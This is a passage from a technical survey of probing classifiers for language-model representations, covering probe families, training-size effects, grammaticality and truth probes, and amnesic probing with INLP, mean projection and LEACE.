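Usable information, description length and Pareto curves all require a choice of probe family. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tries to derive that choice from the principle that a property should be equally easy to extract from two models that behave identically. If two language models give the same scores to every possible next token, then under mild conditions their final-layer vectors can differ only by an affine transformation, $h' = Ah + b$ with an invertible matrix $A$. So for every probe on $h$, the probe family should contain one that gives the same scores on $h'$.

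Linear probes meet this condition, but probes restricted to certain coordinates don't, because a change of coordinates can spread the same information over all coordinates. The paper proves that if the probe functions must also form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only candidates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one. Degree two adds squares and products of coordinates, which lets a probe compute a vector's norm, for example. For a 768-dimensional embedding, going from degree one to degree two raises the number of coefficients from 769 to 296,065.

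The theorem is a weaker argument against probes with a ReLU hidden layer than it may seem. Such a probe can absorb $A$ and $b$ into its first layer, so the family is stable under changes of coordinates. The theorem excludes the family because it isn't a linear space, as the sum of two such probes generally requires a wider hidden layer. The low-rank quadratic probes the paper recommends don't form a linear space either, since the sum of two rank-one probes can have rank two.

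In the main language experiment, the probe judged whether a subject and verb agree in number. Its input was 60 scores from linear probes on the two words' vectors. If plural is +1 and singular is −1, the words agree when the product of their values is +1, so the probe needs quadratic terms. On Pythia models of three sizes, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 and a rank-one quadratic probe reached 0.90 to 0.96. A full quadratic probe overfitted and scored between the two.

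However, the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so no Pythia model had compared them. The quadratic probe must have made the comparison. The result shows that the models represent grammatical number in a form that can be combined by multiplication, but not that they represent agreement. A higher-degree probe can compute properties that the encoder never computed, which is what supporters of simple probes fear.

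The affine symmetry also holds only for the final layer, as the paper acknowledges. Sentence embeddings differ because people usually compare them by cosine similarity. If two encoders give the same cosine similarity for every pair of sentences, their embeddings, once scaled to length one, can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Linear probes also pass the test for this symmetry, with or without a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. A general affine transformation would affect that penalty.

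### How much training data

An ordinary probing score comes from a single training-set size, which is 100,000 examples by default in the SentEval toolkit. To test how much this choice matters, Eger and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, for their seven encoders and nine English tasks. For each pair of sizes, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the encoders' scores and averaged it over the tasks. The table shows the results.

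| Classifier | Lowest for any two sizes | Average over sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Hidden layer | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Rank correlations were similar for most classifiers, but for naive Bayes the lowest was 0.17. An unlucky choice of training size can therefore change the ranking of encoders considerably. These figures somewhat understate the correlations, because Eger and colleagues set any correlation below their significance threshold of about 0.55 to zero.

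Eger and colleagues then looked for settings whose rankings agreed with the consensus of all the others. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest, with 7.6 out of a possible 9 points, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 at 7.3. The extreme sizes, 2,000 and 100,000, were the least stable. This is partly a result of the design, because the ends of a range are on average further from the other values than the middle is. They also warn that agreement between settings doesn't make a ranking correct. If a probe needs 100,000 examples to find a property, the larger training set gives the better answer even though its ranking disagrees with most of the others.

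They then tested Turkish, Russian and Georgian, using logistic regression and about 10,000 examples. English scores did not predict scores in these languages well. Many of the correlations between English and another language were zero under their threshold, and only bigram shift had positive correlations for every pair of languages. Results for the other three languages were more similar to one another than to those for English.

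Grammar may explain some of this, but the data differed too. The word-content task had 30 words instead of 1,000, one Turkish dataset had only 1,642 examples, and the researchers retrained one encoder on machine-translated text. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019) took English and Polish sentences from the same parallel corpus, used datasets of equal size, and found mostly matching results. Eger and colleagues consider their own finding more plausible, but the English-Polish comparison was better controlled.

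The online code reduces the dependence on a single training size by adding up losses over many, but doesn't remove it. In the example with 80 sentences, suppose encoder A's probe never improves beyond a probability of 0.92, while encoder B's reaches 0.98 once it has 80 training labels. After 160 labels, A still has the shorter code, at 35 bits against 37.5. After 320 labels, B is ahead, at 42.5 bits against 55. Half of the labels are in the last block, so performance with plenty of data dominates the total for large datasets. Publishing the whole learning curve avoids this problem, and computing an online code already produces that curve.

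### The same two layers under each measure

Several of these studies probed both of ELMo's LSTM layers for parts of speech, which allows a direct comparison. Each layer counts here as an encoder of words in context. The usable-information figures come from a different corpus than the others.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
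| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Mutual information, if both are invertible | Equal | Equal | Neither |
| Online code, thousands of bits | 96 | 115 | First |
| Usable information beyond the word vectors, by subtraction | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | First |
| Usable information, conditional on the word vectors | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | Too close to call |

Pimentel and colleagues did not test ELMo, but Hewitt and Liang's results allow a rough Pareto comparison of its first and second layers, with control accuracy as a proxy for complexity. By this measure, a linear probe on the second layer is simpler but slightly less accurate than one on the first, so neither layer dominates the other.

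Only selectivity clearly favours the second layer. The conditional result fits the explanation that words are harder to identify from the second layer, because most of the information that layer loses is already in the word vectors. The first layer is the better choice for training a tagger on one layer alone, since it needs fewer examples and gives slightly higher accuracy. If the tagger also receives the input word vectors, the choice of layer hardly matters.

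## Whether the probe found the named property and whether the encoder uses it

Limiting a probe's capacity keeps it from memorising labels, but doesn't determine which property it finds. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, for example, even a very simple probe can score well by tracking the most common tense in the sentence instead of locating the main verb. Even if a probe finds the right property, the encoder may not use it.

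### How a correlate gets into a probe

The mass-mean probe is a convenient example because it needs no training beyond computing two averages. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, define it as follows. Let $\mu^1$ be the average embedding of the sentences that have the property and $\mu^0$ the average of those that don't. The probe is

$$\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

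and it answers yes when $\theta \cdot h > 0$. Li and Kim centre the embeddings first. If the two classes are equally large, their means then lie on opposite sides of the origin, and the probe simply assigns each sentence to the class with the nearer mean.

A probe this simple can still pick up a correlate. Suppose that an embedding is $h = za + cb$ plus noise, where $z$ is the property and $c$ is a correlate. Both are +1 or −1, each value is equally common, and $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions. If $z$ and $c$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference between the class means is

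$$\theta = 2a + 2\rho b$$

so the probe includes the correlate in proportion to $\rho$. If the embedding represents only the correlate, then $a = 0$ and the probe just predicts $c$. Without noise, its accuracy is $(1+\rho)/2$, or 95% for $\rho = 0.9$. On new sentences where $z$ and $c$ are unrelated, it falls to 50%.

A transfer test trains the probe on one construction or dataset and tests it on another where the likely correlates behave differently. Accuracy should drop if the probe relied on those correlates. A second check applies the probe to sentences that differ only in the correlate, where it should do no better than guessing.

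### Grammaticality in 25 language models

Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a grammaticality probe might only be detecting improbable strings. Li and Kim tested for this in 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using the final layer's vector for each sentence's closing punctuation mark. They fitted mass-mean probes on 1,600 sentences at a time and repeated each experiment with different samples. They counted a probe as successful if it did significantly better than probes fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points.

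In the first experiment, the training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. The test sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of English sentence pairs, where each set targets one kind of error. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

Li and Kim then took the 40 BLiMP sets that mark where the error becomes apparent, fitted probes on single sets and tested them on the others. The success rate fell by only 2.2 points on average when they excluded pairs of sets that targeted the same phenomenon, so a probe fitted on one kind of error often detects quite different kinds. Probes on the token just before the error detected essentially nothing, as expected, since the error is not yet apparent there.

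However, a probe can count as successful without being very accurate. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction they found carries over to many constructions, but it separates the sentences rather weakly.

Li and Kim separated grammaticality from probability by taking their grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth and their ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked only probability would then learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical, and would score below 50% on ordinary sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

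They also used 26 datasets that contrast other properties, such as plausibility, vividness and truth. Probes fitted on grammaticality succeeded on these in 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% for transfer between grammatical datasets, so the overlap is small but real. To remove it, they computed a mass-mean direction $\phi$ for the other properties and subtracted the part of $\theta$ that lies along it:

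$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

The adjusted probes did almost as well as the originals. When $\phi$ instead came from other grammatical datasets, the probes could no longer detect errors, so the adjustment can remove a shared signal. But it only covers the correlates that Li and Kim thought to include.

For the two Llama models among the five strongest, probes fitted on English succeeded on other languages nearly as often as probes fitted on those languages. For OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the English-fitted probes dropped sharply on other languages.

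### Training on synthetic errors

Wang and colleagues made the transfer test harder by training on errors that hardly resemble natural ones. They altered 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive tokens. They tested logistic-regression probes from six language models on sentences written or collected by linguists. The table gives the approximate range of AUC across the six models and the result of ranking sentences by the probability the model assigns them.

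| | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.72–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA (sentences from the linguistics literature) | 0.75–0.82 | 0.63–0.69 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.58–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |

The probe clearly leads on all three, although its scores on SyntaxGym are low. On six other languages, the English-trained probes from four of the models always matched or beat sentence probability on AUC.

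Wang and colleagues also tested pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe distinguished these sentences less well than sentence probability did, as a grammaticality probe should. Comparing the probe with chance is a stricter test, because a probe can do worse than sentence probability and still respond to plausibility.

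The probe's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.47 with sentence probability, although a ridge regression on the same layers predicted sentence probability with an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.73. The vectors therefore contained information about sentence probability, but the probe mostly relied on something else.

Transfer was much easier in the other direction. Probes trained on BLiMP detected the synthetic errors with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. A transfer score therefore depends heavily on how obvious the errors in the test set are, and training on crude errors and testing on subtle ones is more informative than the reverse.

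### Truth and misuse

Mass-mean probes are also a common way to look for truthfulness in language models, where the same problem arises. Li and Kim cite a 2025 hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near true statements in training text, and false ones near false ones, which would encourage a model to separate the two. If so, a truth probe may partly track the kind of text a statement would normally appear in. It could then fail on falsehoods written in the style of an encyclopedia, so a good test set should include some.

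Even a change in length can break a probe, as Google DeepMind found when it tried its probes for cyberattack requests on long prompts.

### Properties that the training task can't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether encoders represent properties that are useless for their training task. The task was natural language inference, in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense doesn't vary in this subset, it can't help predict the answer. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

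For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random MultiNLI samples of the same size, in which the property varied. They probed all the encoders on the tense and number tasks from SentEval, using a network with 200 hidden units. The table shows accuracies for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence; guessing gives 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
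|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (GloVe) | Varies | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained (GloVe) | Constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Varies | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference, with a gap of at most 2.7 points across all four encoder designs. A high score on tense therefore doesn't show that an encoder learned to represent tense because inference requires it.

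The starting word vectors made a much larger difference. GloVe vectors already encode tense and number, and an encoder that starts with them can pass this information on to its embeddings. With random starting vectors, the tense score falls by about 19 points. The remaining score may not reflect any grammatical knowledge, because the probe could get it by recognising words. Word counts alone gave similar or higher scores in Conneau and colleagues' experiments.

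The control isn't perfect. Ravichander and colleagues assigned tense with a parser and simple rules that agree with the SentEval labels 89.4% of the time. If the error rate is the same on MultiNLI, about a fifth of the pairs contain at least one sentence with the wrong tense label. Holding tense constant also makes it useless for the task without training the encoder to discard it.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test with artificial strings. They generated premises and hypotheses from the letters "a" and "b", and defined a pair as an entailment if both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The encoder solved the task perfectly, and a probe still predicted with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a "c".

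Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less of this irrelevant information, so spare capacity is probably part of the explanation. An untrained LSTM might also preserve the "c", in which case training failed to erase it.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove information about the "c" from the embeddings by training the encoder to defeat a classifier that detected it. That classifier ended up at or below chance, but a new one trained on the finished embeddings was 94.5% to 100% accurate, so the encoder had learned to defeat the first classifier without removing the information.

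### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from the model's vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT's vectors for words in context. If BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, deleting that information should make its predictions worse.

They deleted it by a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Train a linear probe for the property, take its weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, and remove that direction from every vector:

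$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

The next step is to train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

Any damage to a vector can hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct label back to the model and retrains the output layer, which should restore the predictions if only the label was missing.

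Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a probe finding information that BERT's output layer does not use. A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when Elazar and colleagues removed this information from the last layer, BERT's word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%.

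That result applies only to the last layer. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers. A lack of effect can also mean that the removal was incomplete. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers often recovered the property.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probing accuracy and the effect of removing a property. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this is weak evidence on its own. Belinkov contrasts the study with earlier work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal state and improved its handling of agreement. The two findings are compatible, since a model can use only some of the properties that probes find.

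### How much damage removal does

Removing dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to its head, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, a much larger drop than removing phrase boundaries caused. However, this meant removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector, and removing as many random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%, so the larger drop is only weak evidence that dependency labels matter more.

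Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the mean vector for that label and the mean for all the others, which is again the mass-mean direction. LEACE also removes few directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

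| | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeated INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For dependency labels, this was almost inevitable because the random control removed 779 directions, more than the vector has dimensions, which left nothing of the vector.

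With the gentler methods, the random controls barely affect performance, but the targeted removals still lower it. This is much better evidence that BERT uses these properties, though the estimated effect is far smaller. Removing dependency labels lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

### The objection from correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that removing a property can also damage features that are only correlated with it. They prove that a probe may rely on these correlated features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

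Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In a small case with four examples, the first coordinate represents the property to be removed, and the model uses only the second for its task.

| Property | Original vector | After one step of INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Yes | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
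| No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| No | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

The first coordinate alone separates the yes examples from the no examples with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, because the second coordinate adds to the distance between the two closest examples. A maximum-margin probe therefore weights the coordinates equally, even though the second is unrelated to the property across all four examples.

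Removing the probe's direction sends two of the examples to the origin, where the model can no longer do its task. Performance drops, so someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model used the property. The property also remains in the other two examples. A second step of INLP would remove it, but would also remove all other information.

Mean projection avoids the error here because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. It wouldn't help if the two features were truly correlated, because the difference between the class means would then include the task feature, just as $\theta$ included the correlate $\rho b$ earlier. LEACE has the same limitation. It removes all linear information about the property, so it has to alter any task feature that helps to predict the property linearly. Grammatical properties are heavily correlated with one another, so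 part of the 7 to 15 points for dependency labels may be due to other properties, such as parts of speech.

Giving the label back only partly resolves the question. Accuracy rose to almost 97% after mean projection and LEACE, above the original 94.1%, but the output layer was retrained with this extra information and could have used it to compensate for other losses.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure with separately trained probes. Their completeness score $C$ measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and $S$ measures how little it changes another one. (They call $S$ selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.) They combine the two as

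$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

which is zero for an intervention that does nothing, since $C$ is then zero.

They tested this on BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". They trained the measuring probes on data where the two were unrelated, so neither probe could rely on the wrong noun.

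Every method traded one score against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that changed singular to plural, or the reverse, were far more reliable than methods that tried to delete grammatical number. They may be a better choice for testing whether the encoder uses number, although checking whether the change succeeded still requires a probe.

### Correlations with performance in applications

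Sentence embeddings are usually an encoder's final output, so the practical question is often whether a property helps an application. Conneau and colleagues compared probing scores with results on applications such as sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and semantic similarity, using more than 40 embeddings. Word content correlated positively with every application, and length correlated negatively with most of them. After word content, the two tasks with the most positive correlations were odd man out and coordination inversion.

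Conneau and colleagues conclude that these applications don't require very abstract knowledge, and that a model can do fairly well on them using the words alone. This is plausible, but the correlations can't show that the applications use the word information, because the training task could explain both the word-probe and application scores. Encoders trained on natural language inference did best on the applications and also retained words well, but inference training might improve application scores for some other reason.

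The 40 embeddings also aren't 40 independent cases, since many share an architecture or a training task. The probing scores aren't independent of one another either. Among the eight versions of the max-pooling LSTM, length and word content have a rank correlation of about −0.55, largely because the auto-encoder and the parse-tree encoder score very high on length and very low on word content. The positive correlation for word content and the negative one for length may partly reflect the same few encoders.

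A negative correlation is even easier to misread. The number tasks correlated negatively with several similarity and sentiment datasets, but this doesn't show that erasing grammatical number from an embedding would improve its sentiment scores. Testing that would require removing number from a fixed encoder's embeddings and rerunning the application, with the same controls that amnesic probing needs.
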